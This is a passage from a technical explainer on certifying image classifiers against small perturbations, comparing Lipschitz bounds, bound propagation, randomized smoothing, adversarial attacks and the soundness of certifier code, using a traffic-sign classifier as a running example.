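A radius of 1 on a 224 × 224 picture covers almost the same uniform change as a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) on a 32 × 32 picture. If a system shrinks the large picture to the small size by averaging 7 × 7 blocks of pixels, the L2 size of any change is divided by at least 7, so a certified radius of 0.141 for the small picture guarantees a radius of 0.99 for the large one. A classifier that works directly on the large picture and certifies only 0.141 has a guarantee seven times weaker than that.

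*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which certifies classifiers by taking a vote over many noisy copies of a picture, acknowledges that a fixed L2 radius is "less impressive" at higher resolution. It argues that certified radii can grow with resolution because larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content disappears. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that radii did grow when pictures differed only in scale, but that the radius at a fixed noise level did not increase substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Those datasets differ in task as well as resolution, but the result is a reason not to assume that radii will grow automatically with resolution.

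Benchmark results therefore need to be adjusted for image resolution before they are compared. Hu and colleagues report ImageNet results of 22.4% certified at a radius of 1 and 41.2% certified at 36/255. The 22.4% figure is fairer to compare with CIFAR-10 results at 36/255, because the visible changes are about equal. For a camera system, the relevant resolution is that of the image entering the classifier, after any cropping and resizing.

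### How looseness reduces the certified share

If the upper bound on a classifier's Lipschitz constant is k times the true value, every certified radius is divided by k, and an image needs k times the margin to be certified at a given radius. The number of certificates lost at that radius depends on how many images have margins large enough for the true constant but too small for the bound.

Suppose the sign classifier has a true Lipschitz constant of 1 and classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. At ε = 36/255, a picture needs a margin of about 0.2 to be certified if the bound on that constant is exact, 0.6 if the bound is 3 times the true value, and 2.0 if it is 10 times the true value.

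| Margin | Correct pictures | Certified if k = 1 | Certified if k = 3 | Certified if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 2.0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Above 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 90 | 75 | 35 | 2 |

The certified robust accuracy falls from 75% to 35% to 2%, although the network and its predictions do not change. At k = 3, the certified radius of the stop sign with a margin of 0.34 shrinks from 0.24 to 0.08, so the image no longer counts toward the certified accuracy.

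A bound that is k times too large certifies the same images at radius ε as an exact bound certifies at k · ε. Results published at several radii therefore show how much a looser bound would reduce the share of images certified. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained certifies 81.7% of test images at 36/255. If the only available bound for that network were 2 instead of 1, the share would fall to 68.6%, which is what the network now certifies at 72/255. With a bound of 3, it would fall to 55.8%, the current result at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a bound of 3 would reduce the share from 35.0% to 18.0%.

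Leino and colleagues measured how loose the product bound was for their own networks by comparing it with the steepest slope they could find. The bound was at most 1.2 times the true maximum slope on MNIST, 1.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 times on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, replacing the bound (15.8) with the steepest slope found (11.0) would raise certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%. The 64% isn't a valid certified accuracy, because a steeper slope may exist, but no tighter global bound could exceed it for that network. When a bound is already this tight, tightening it further can bring only modest gains.

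### What happens to rejected pictures

An engineer can use certificates only as test-set evidence and let the vehicle act on every prediction. A low certified share then weakens the evidence but does not affect how the vehicle operates. If the classifier instead abstains whenever a margin is too small, the vehicle also loses correct predictions.

The loss is clean accuracy minus certified robust accuracy. The largest CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and loses 11 points, so about one in eight of its correct predictions is not certified. Their ImageNet network has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and loses 18.6 points at a radius of 1, so nearly half of its correct predictions are not certified.

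These figures leave out the wrong predictions that abstention removes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for any component that rejects predictions. In the simplest version for classifiers, safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the monitor rejects a wrong prediction, residual hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong prediction, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one.

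Suppose that seven of the sign classifier's ten errors have margins below 0.2, two between 0.2 and 0.6, and one between 0.6 and 2.0.

| Looseness | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 3% | 15% |
| 3 | 9% | 1% | 55% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 88% |

The loosest bound gives the lowest residual hazard because it makes the classifier reject almost every input. An engineer who counted only errors on accepted inputs would prefer the least useful certificate, so a safety argument also has to report the loss of availability from rejected inputs.

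Low availability is also a problem for other kinds of monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a program that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. It made errors on about 20% of the test pictures. Three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position, the general appearance of the picture and the network's internal values, together rejected about half of the errors, with a 31% loss of availability. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems. Their monitors did not use Lipschitz certificates, but the result suggests that a certified classifier with a similar loss of availability would be hard to defend.

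The availability cost per picture can also be a poor guide to the availability cost for the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians and stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm. The availability cost was 6.5% when counted per picture, but 80% when they included the car's behaviour, because one false alarm ended the drive. The monitor prevented only half of the accidents. The simulation is harsh because the car never restarts after stopping, but even a car that did would brake often. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 6.5% means about two false alarms every second.

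Rejecting a prediction can even reduce safety. In another of their experiments, a drone looks for an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. Rejecting a good site may therefore make the drone land somewhere worse.

A vehicle that reads signs has gentler options. It can keep its last certified reading, slow down, consult a map, or pass the picture to a slower and more precise verifier, a fallback that Leino and colleagues suggest. It also sees each sign in many frames. With an exact bound, the sign classifier above rejects 22% of pictures. Rejections in different frames are not independent, because a faded sign in poor light is likely to have a small margin in every frame. The chance of rejecting ten frames in a row is therefore higher than the roughly one in four million that independence would give. Engineers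 need to measure abstention on recorded sequences as well as on separate pictures.

### Three causes of a weak certificate

A network can have a large margin and still get a weak certificate. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary 56-layer residual network (ResNet-56) had a margin of 10.2, but its predicted class changed at an L2 distance of about 0.07, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about a third of a grey level. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, although its margin, calculated from the √2 formula, was only about 0.34, roughly a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

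The ResNet is fragile at this picture. The class flips at 0.07, so no calculation can certify a larger radius. Any valid Lipschitz bound in the √2 formula must therefore be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 103, even if it covers only the region around this picture. Training only for larger margins does not help, because the network can scale up all its scores. The remedy is to retrain with a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

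**Loose bound.** Suppose instead that a picture has a margin of 1.5, the best available bound is 10, and the steepest slope anyone can find is 2. The certified radius is 0.11, but an exact constant could give up to 0.53. Pairwise constants, semidefinite programming or a local bound may recover part of the difference. The local bounds in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* were many orders of magnitude smaller than a product bound of about 31 billion, but the network had only five inputs. Measurements by Leino and colleagues are more relevant to image classifiers. Around CIFAR-10 test pictures, the steepest local slope they found averaged 3.7, less than a quarter of their global bound, so local bounds could help.

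A certificate can be too weak because the image's margin is small. In a 1-Lipschitz network, an image with a margin of 0.10 has a certified radius of 0.07. If the search finds a slope of 0.95, the exact Lipschitz constant is at least 0.95, so using it could raise the radius to at most 0.074. Brau and colleagues describe a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins as "certifiable but useless". The remedy is to train with one of the margin-rewarding losses described earlier. A higher temperature setting increases the share of images certified at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. The EMMA loss adapts its offset to the current runner-up class, so training concentrates on the class most likely to overtake the correct one.

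The training radius also has to suit the claim. Hu and colleagues trained each ImageNet network with a maximum radius 1.5 times the one they tested, and the network for a radius of 1 had clean accuracy 16 percentage points lower than the network for 36/255. Some pictures, such as a sign half hidden by a branch, are ambiguous, so a small margin is appropriate and abstaining may be the right response.

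An attack and a search for steep slopes can usually tell these causes apart. The attack shows whether a nearby picture has a different class, and the search limits how loose the bound can be. More than one cause can affect the same network. For example, Leino and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 85.7% clean accuracy. An attack at 36/255 reduced its accuracy to 31.9%, so even a perfect verifier could have certified no more than that, and the product bound certified nothing.

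### A decision procedure

Before starting, the engineer should set the share of pictures the claim requires and the loss of availability the vehicle can tolerate, so that the results don't influence either limit.

1. Express the disturbance in the claim in grey levels, and convert it to an L2 size ε at the resolution of the classifier's input.
2. Using test pictures from the operational design domain, measure certified robust accuracy at ε. If it meets the required share, go to step 5.
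3. Attack the correctly classified pictures that have no certificate. If many of them change class within ε despite large margins, retrain the network with a limit on its Lipschitz constant and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, compare the Lipschitz bound with the steepest slope found. If the bound is several times larger, try a tighter method. If the two are close, train for larger margins. Then return to step 2.
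5. If the vehicle will abstain during operation, simulate its response to abstentions on recorded sequences, and measure residual hazard and availability cost for the whole vehicle.
6. If the certificate still misses either limit, restrict the claim to a smaller disturbance that is still worth ruling out, or base the claim on other evidence.

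## How do these certificates compare with other verifiers and with testing?

A Lipschitz certificate usually relies on one constant for the whole network. Other proof methods analyse each image separately, which takes more computation but can give larger certified radii. Tests can show where a classifier fails and how often, but they cannot prove a radius.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from a set of images, such as every image within ε of a given image of a stop sign, and computes layer by layer which values the network's units can take. If the lowest possible margin is above zero, the network assigns every image in the set the same class.

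The simplest version, interval bounds, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Its weakness is that it ignores how the units depend on each other. Take a toy network with a single input x and the margin

margin = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x + 0.2.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the margin ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x + 0.2 stays positive for x between −1 and 1. The first two terms always add up to x, so the margin is 0.2 for every input. Interval bounds combine the lowest value of ReLU(x), which is 0, with the highest values of ReLU(−x) and x, which are both 1. This gives a lower bound of −1.8, so the proof fails, even though no single x produces all three values.

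CROWN, a tighter method, bounds each unit by straight-line functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, so that terms can cancel. A unit that is always on or always off is already a straight line. For a unit that could be either, CROWN encloses the ReLU curve between two lines. In the toy network, ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, and ReLU(x) is at least a · x for any slope a between 0 and 1. Together these give

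margin ≥ (a − 0.5) · x − 0.3.

A refinement called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. The best slope here is 0.5, which gives a lower limit of −0.3, much better than −1.8 but still too low to prove anything. The Lipschitz method also fails on this example. Its product bound is 2 for the ReLU terms plus 1 for the x term, so the certified radius is 0.2/3, or about 0.07.

Training can make even interval bounds nearly exact. Lai and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network, trained for interval bounds, that classifies 35.4% of test images correctly under attack at an L-infinity size of 8/255 and has a certified accuracy of 35.3% at that size. Only about 0.1% of test images withstand the attack without being certified, but the network's clean accuracy is only 48.9%. 1-Lipschitz networks involve a similar trade-off between tight bounds and clean accuracy.

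### Complete verification by branch and bound

When bound propagation fails, a complete verifier can split the problem by picking a unit that could be on or off and treating the two cases separately. In the toy network, splitting at x = 0 determines whether each unit is on or off. For positive x the margin is x − 0 − x + 0.2, and for negative x it is 0 + x − x + 0.2. Both equal 0.2, so one split completes the proof.

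Real networks need many splits. The verifier discards each case it can prove and splits the others again, until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, reduces the number of cases by using each split in the bound propagation, and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares such tools on equal-cost hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first out of 13 tools, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that it also won every year from 2021 to 2025. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer, so an unsound tool has little chance of winning.

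The benchmarks give an idea of the scale these tools attempt:

- VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, with changes that range from a single pixel to all 150,528 values.
- Two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with two or three layers and clean accuracy of about 60%. The tools have 100 seconds per picture to settle robustness at an L-infinity size of 1/255.
- Three traffic-sign classifiers, most of whose weights are restricted to 1 or −1. The most accurate reads 96% of German signs correctly. The limit is 480 seconds per picture.

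Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but bound propagation can still handle the transformers because it only has to cover a small set of images. The share of problems that a tool solves is not a certified robust accuracy, because the organisers of several benchmarks made the contest harder by removing images that a simpler method could already verify.

Complete verifiers are useful during development, but their time limits are too long for checking every image from a live camera. At 30 frames a second, a camera delivers 3,000 new images in 100 seconds.

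### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead of analysing it. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the picture, and returns the class that wins most often. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the top class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then

certified L2 radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

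where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

Brau and colleagues show that this formula is the familiar division of a margin by a Lipschitz constant. The score of each class is Φ⁻¹(p), which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ whatever the underlying network. The gap between two scores therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of change in the input, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the formula.

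A classifier with a straight boundary shows where 1/σ comes from. If the picture is at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ), so the score is d/σ. Moving the picture 0.1 closer to the boundary lowers the score by 0.1/σ, and no classifier's score can change faster than this.

The constant depends only on the noise, so a deep network is no harder to certify than a shallow one. This avoids the loose product bound, but 1/σ is itself a worst-case bound over all possible networks. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applied smoothing to LiResNet, which already has a controlled Lipschitz constant. Taking that constant into account brought the certified radii closer to the results of attacks. However, the adjusted radii were estimates, because local Lipschitz constants are hard to compute exactly.

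**Why the guarantee is probabilistic.** Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if every copy receives the same class, a small sample can support only a modest radius. With σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error, unanimous votes certify these radii:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
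|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues say that randomized smoothing usually needs thousands to tens of thousands of predictions per picture. They also argue that even a 0.1% false-certificate rate makes the method unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. At 30 frames a second, that rate would allow one false certificate every 33 seconds on average.

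The objection about cost seems stronger to me than the one about probability, and safety engineers accept small probabilities of failure all the time.

When the votes are unanimous, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. But most vehicles can't run thousands of predictions per frame.

In return, smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz networks do. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) compared published results on CIFAR-10. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the best smoothed classifier, which removes the noise with an image generator before classifying, certified 65.5% of test images, while the paper's own Lipschitz network certified 52.2%. At a radius of 1, the gap was under five points. Larger Lipschitz networks have not closed the gap at the middle radii. The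 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255 (0.42), still below the smoothed classifier's 65.5% at the larger, harder radius of 0.5.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of Lipschitz certificates and smoothing on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz network certified 81.8% of pixels in about 0.1 seconds per picture, while smoothing certified 83.1% in about 62 seconds. At 0.17, smoothing certified 84.8% in about the same time as before, compared with 77.3% for the Lipschitz network. When both methods were applied to the same Lipschitz network, on smaller pictures of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each picture to do better than the Lipschitz bound.

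A smoothed certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the vehicle runs the underlying network once per frame, certificates computed in the laboratory for a smoothed version prove nothing about that network's predictions.

### The four methods side by side

| Method | Guarantee | Usual norm | Cost per picture | Largest networks | Use at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound on a 1-Lipschitz network | Certain, but incomplete | L2 | One prediction | 2 billion parameters | Yes |
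| Bound propagation | Certain, but incomplete | L-infinity | About two predictions for intervals, many more for CROWN | 138 million parameters attempted | Only intervals, on networks trained for them |
| Branch and bound | Certain, and complete if it finishes | L-infinity | Seconds to minutes, sometimes no answer | 138 million parameters attempted | No |
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% | L2 | Usually thousands of predictions | Any network that tolerates the noise | Rarely |

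"Certain" here assumes exact arithmetic; the rounding errors that verifiers such as ERAN have to allow for are a separate question.

### What an attack adds to a certificate

An attack searches for a picture within ε that changes the class. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, works like this:

1. Start from the original picture or a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how each pixel value affects the error.
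3. Change the pixel values by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds ε, move back to the nearest allowed picture.
5. Repeat, often for 10 to 100 steps.

PGD can miss adversarial examples when its step size is poor or the gradient is misleading, which makes a classifier look more robust than it is. AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks that need no tuning. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) lists them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the class, and Square changes random square patches without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

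A successful attack gives an upper limit on the true robust radius, and a certificate gives a lower one. If the stop sign has a certified radius of 0.24 and an attack changes its predicted class at 0.40, its true robust radius lies between the two. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) divides the field the same way, with formal verification for lower limits and adversarial testing for upper ones.

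On a test set, the true robust accuracy lies between certified and empirical robust accuracy. The gap between the two is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that are neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked.

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective* reports this gap for 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack and the L2 norm:

| Perturbation size | Empirical minus certified robust accuracy, at most |
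|---|---|
| 36/255 | 4.5 points |
| 72/255 | 9.6 points |
| 108/255 | 14.1 points |
| 255/255 | 21.7 points |

At 36/255, even a perfect verifier could add no more than 4.5 points, so a better network would help more than a better proof. At 255/255, more than a fifth of the test images may be undecided, so a tighter verifier might be worth the extra computation.

Massena and colleagues found the same widening gap when they attacked 500 pet pictures with three methods and kept the worst result for each picture. They suggest that the bound becomes looser at larger sizes because it allows for combinations of output changes that no input can produce. The attacks may also miss some successful changes, which would explain part of the gap.

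Better training has raised certified accuracy above older test results. Hu, Leino and colleagues report that their network's certified robust accuracy was higher than the empirical robust accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks.

### Why L2 and L-infinity results do not compare

Brau and colleagues report that the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 74%. It comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, and used 300 million generated images. The largest LipNeXt has a certified robust accuracy of 81.7%, but the higher figure does not mean that it is more robust than the adversarially trained network.

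The 74% figure is for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, while the 81.7% figure is for L2 changes of up to 36/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74, more than 12 times the L2 limit. At that L-infinity size, the best certified figure in Lai and colleagues' comparison is 35.3%, so the accuracy measured with attacks is still far above the accuracy that can be proved.

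BRONet, one of the 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier, shows how comparing L2 results with L-infinity results can mislead. It certifies 70.6% of pictures at an L2 size of 36/255, but its accuracy under attack is 21.0% at an L-infinity size of 8/255 and 68.8% at 2/255. An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 111/255 to cover every L-infinity change of size 2/255, and BRONet certifies only 42.5% of pictures at 108/255. A network trained for bound propagation certifies 62.6% at an L-infinity size of 2/255, so it provides the stronger proof for a claim about L-infinity changes, although BRONet does slightly better under attack.

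### What random tests can show

Random testing estimates how often a classifier fails under changes that occur by chance. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. That is more than three years of frames from one camera, and successive frames are far from independent. This calculation also requires that the trials resemble actual use and that someone knows the right answer for each.

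We can learn nothing about the worst case from random tests that find no failures. Suppose the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit" is straight and lies at an L2 distance of 0.24 from a 32 × 32 colour picture. Random noise with a total L2 size of about 1 has a standard deviation of 0.018 in each pixel value, and the same standard deviation in the direction straight towards the boundary. To cross the boundary, the noise would have to reach 13 standard deviations in that direction, which has a probability below 10⁻³⁸, so no feasible number of random tests would find a change that an attack could find in a few steps.

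By the same arithmetic, testing is more useful than a certificate when the hazard is random noise. The certificate in this example could cover noise only up to 0.24, but noise four times as large is harmless in practice.

The 3/n rule also applies to certificates computed on a test set. If a classifier correctly classifies and certifies all of 3,000 independently chosen signs, up to about 0.1% of similar signs may still lack a correct, certified prediction.

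### A study of everyday changes

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared a Lipschitz-style bound with statistical ones. They applied six mild changes to images: a 2-degree rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They measured how far each change moved the classifier's scores. A change can flip the predicted class only if the margin is at most √2 times that distance, which is the inequality behind the Lipschitz certificate.

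They divided the images into ten groups by margin and tried to bound how often each change would flip the predicted class. The observed flip rate averaged 5.4%.

| Bound on the flip rate | How it works | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-shaped | 100% if the margin is below the largest scaled score movement on a separate calibration set, otherwise 0% | 59.9% |
| Calibrated | The share of calibration pictures whose scaled score movement was at least as large as the margin | 22.9% |
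| Calibrated, with a correction for sample size | The same share plus a statistical safety allowance | 26.8% |

The Lipschitz-shaped bound was 100%, which made it useless, in the 55% of comparisons with low margins. A single extreme calibration image sets this bound's threshold for all the other images. The calibrated bounds use the whole range of score movements, but they were still four to five times the observed flip rate, partly because a large movement in the scores does not always reduce the margin.

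Kalita and Singh's result shows that a worst-case threshold can be a poor predictor of how often everyday image changes cause errors. It isn't evidence against certificates for 1-Lipschitz networks, because they tested ordinary networks and used measured score movements instead of a proven constant.

They also used the calibration data to set a certification rule. For each of 1,000 unlabelled pictures, they recorded √2 times the largest score movement under the six changes. The threshold was the 951st smallest of these values, and the rule certified any new picture whose margin exceeded it. If the new pictures come from the same source as the calibration set, the probability that a picture is certified and then flips under one of the six changes is at most 5%. The observed rate stayed within this bound in all 84 runs and averaged 0.02%.

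Like a Lipschitz certificate, this check takes only one prediction at run time. Its coverage ranged from 1.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures for convolutional networks to 63.5% of pictures in another dataset for transformers. It does not protect against changes outside the six.

A vehicle could instead apply the six changes to every frame and check whether the class stays the same. On unaltered pictures, this consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at separating correct from wrong predictions, and it took seven predictions per picture. It was much better than confidence at detecting PGD attacks. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but at an L-infinity size of 4/255, doing so reduced the share of attacks that changed the class from 98% to 6%.

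### When each kind of evidence is worth its cost

Attacks are the best place to start because they are quick and a single success disproves a claim of robustness. If PGD changes the classifier's predictions on most of the test signs within the claimed ε, there is no reason to attempt a proof.

A 1-Lipschitz network is the strongest option for checking every camera frame, provided that the claim concerns small L2 changes and the vehicle can tolerate the loss of clean accuracy. If the claim covers only a short list of mild changes and a small error rate is acceptable, Kalita and Singh's calibrated threshold may be enough, without retraining the network.

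Bound propagation suits claims about L-infinity changes, especially if the engineer can train the network for it. Smoothing is worth considering when the claim needs a large L2 radius and there is time for thousands of predictions. For random sensor noise, a large random test is more relevant than any of these proofs. Tests with real weather and camera changes cover disturbances that fall outside any small radius.

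A complete verifier is most useful on the images that faster methods leave undecided. Suppose the sign classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. The Lipschitz certificate covers 780 of them, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 60 of the other 170. A complete verifier that supports the claim's norm and takes 100 seconds per image needs about three hours for the remaining 110, compared with 26 hours for all 950. If it proves 70 robust, finds counterexamples for 10 and runs out of time on 30, the true robust accuracy on this test set is between 85% and 88%, and a cautious safety argument would use 85%.

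## Can the computed certificate itself be trusted?

The formula for the certified radius is proved for real numbers, but the certifier and the network are both programs. The certifier's algorithm may approximate the Lipschitz constant from below, its code may contain mistakes, and computer arithmetic rounds. Any of these can produce a false certificate, meaning that a change within the certified radius flips the image's class.

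### Approaching the norm from below or above

Power iteration, the usual way to find a layer's spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced an alternative in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping early only makes the radius smaller than it needs to be. It works on the whole matrix M instead of a vector:

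1. Compute MᵀM, whose singular values are the squares of M's.
2. Repeat this on the result, n times in all. The largest singular value increasingly dominates the others.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the final matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm.
4. Take the square root n times to undo the squaring.

For example, let M = diag(1, 0.9), which has a spectral norm of 1, and start power iteration from the vector (1, 1).

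| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

After four rounds, power iteration's estimate is still 1.5% too low. Twenty such layers in a row have a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of their estimates is 0.74, so every certified radius is 35% too large. If power iteration started from (0, 1) instead, it would return 0.9 no matter how many rounds it ran, though a random start makes this very unlikely.

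Power iteration can converge much more slowly in large layers. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) considers a matrix with 65,536 rows whose largest singular value is only slightly above the others. For a network of 27 such layers, it calculates that an error below 10% takes at least 1,000 steps per layer, and an error below 1% takes at least 10,000. The matrix was constructed to be a hard case, but training may push real networks towards it, because weights look better than they are when power iteration underestimates their norm. The post warns that some published robustness figures may be too high for this reason.

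A certificate can still be correct despite an underestimate of a few per cent if the product bound is loose enough, but nothing guarantees this. The post also derives a high-probability limit on the error after a given number of steps, which an engineer could add as an allowance. A simpler solution is to use power iteration during training, where speed matters most, and compute the final bound once by Gram iteration.

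### Mistakes in the code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, the method that trains networks with an extra class for abstention.

The most dramatic flaw was in the power iteration routine. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds a tiny number each time it rescales a vector. When a layer's weights are very small, that number is no longer negligible and makes the computed Lipschitz constant too low. Tobler and colleagues prepared an MNIST network, with no robustness training, to trigger the flaw. The code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 size of 1.58. Attacks then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. The test set has 10,000 images, so at most about 13% can be robust at that size.

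Another flaw was that the code ignored every class whose score equalled the top score when it compared the top class with its rivals. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the code certified the image at any perturbation size, although such an image lies exactly on a class boundary. The remaining flaw was that rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero when the weights were extremely small, so the code again certified every image at any perturbation size.

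These flaws appear only with unusual weights or a specially crafted input, so ordinary benchmark results would not reveal them. On three normally trained networks, the GloRo code's certified robust accuracy was within 0.22 points of a formally verified certifier's. Reproducing a published accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a certifier is sound.

Other kinds of verifier have had bugs too. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which tests verifiers on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. α,β-CROWN regularly wins VNN-COMP, so success in that competition does not establish soundness. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so a false proof incurs no penalty if every tool misses the counterexample.

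### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each routine must guarantee, and Dafny accepts the code only if it can prove the guarantee for every permitted input. The main guarantee here is that whenever the certifier returns "certified", the classifier assigns the same class to every input within the stated distance.

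The program computes a Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes, using Gram iteration. It uses exact fractions because ordinary computer arithmetic would round. The fractions would soon become unmanageably long, so the program cuts them to 16 decimal places after each iteration and adds a limit on the resulting error to the bound. It then certifies each prediction by comparing the margins with the stored bounds, which takes about 8 milliseconds.

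| Dataset | L2 size | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 19 hours |

The proof itself barely reduces certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figures are low because the certifier handles only networks of dense layers with ReLU and no biases. The best convolutional and LipNeXt models are far more accurate, but none has a certifier with this level of proof.

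The proof also assumes some standard facts about matrix norms. More importantly, it assumes that the network itself computes in real arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

### Rounding in the network

Most networks run in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 in float32 gives 16,777,216 again, because the exact sum needs a 25th binary digit. This rounding makes a network's computed scores change in small jumps. It can separate the scores of two inputs by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant.

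A Lipschitz bound is not always conservative enough to absorb these tiny errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched near the class boundaries of the three networks in the table above. The search found false certificates from the Dafny certifier for all three, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Changing one pixel value by a single grey level has an L2 size of 0.0039, about 2,000 times the largest of these radii, so no two different 8-bit images are that close together.

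Murray then attacked every certified test image at the standard sizes, allowing only 8-bit images, and found no counterexample. For these networks, the margins usually exceed the minimum by far more than the rounding error, but the certifier never checks the size of that error.

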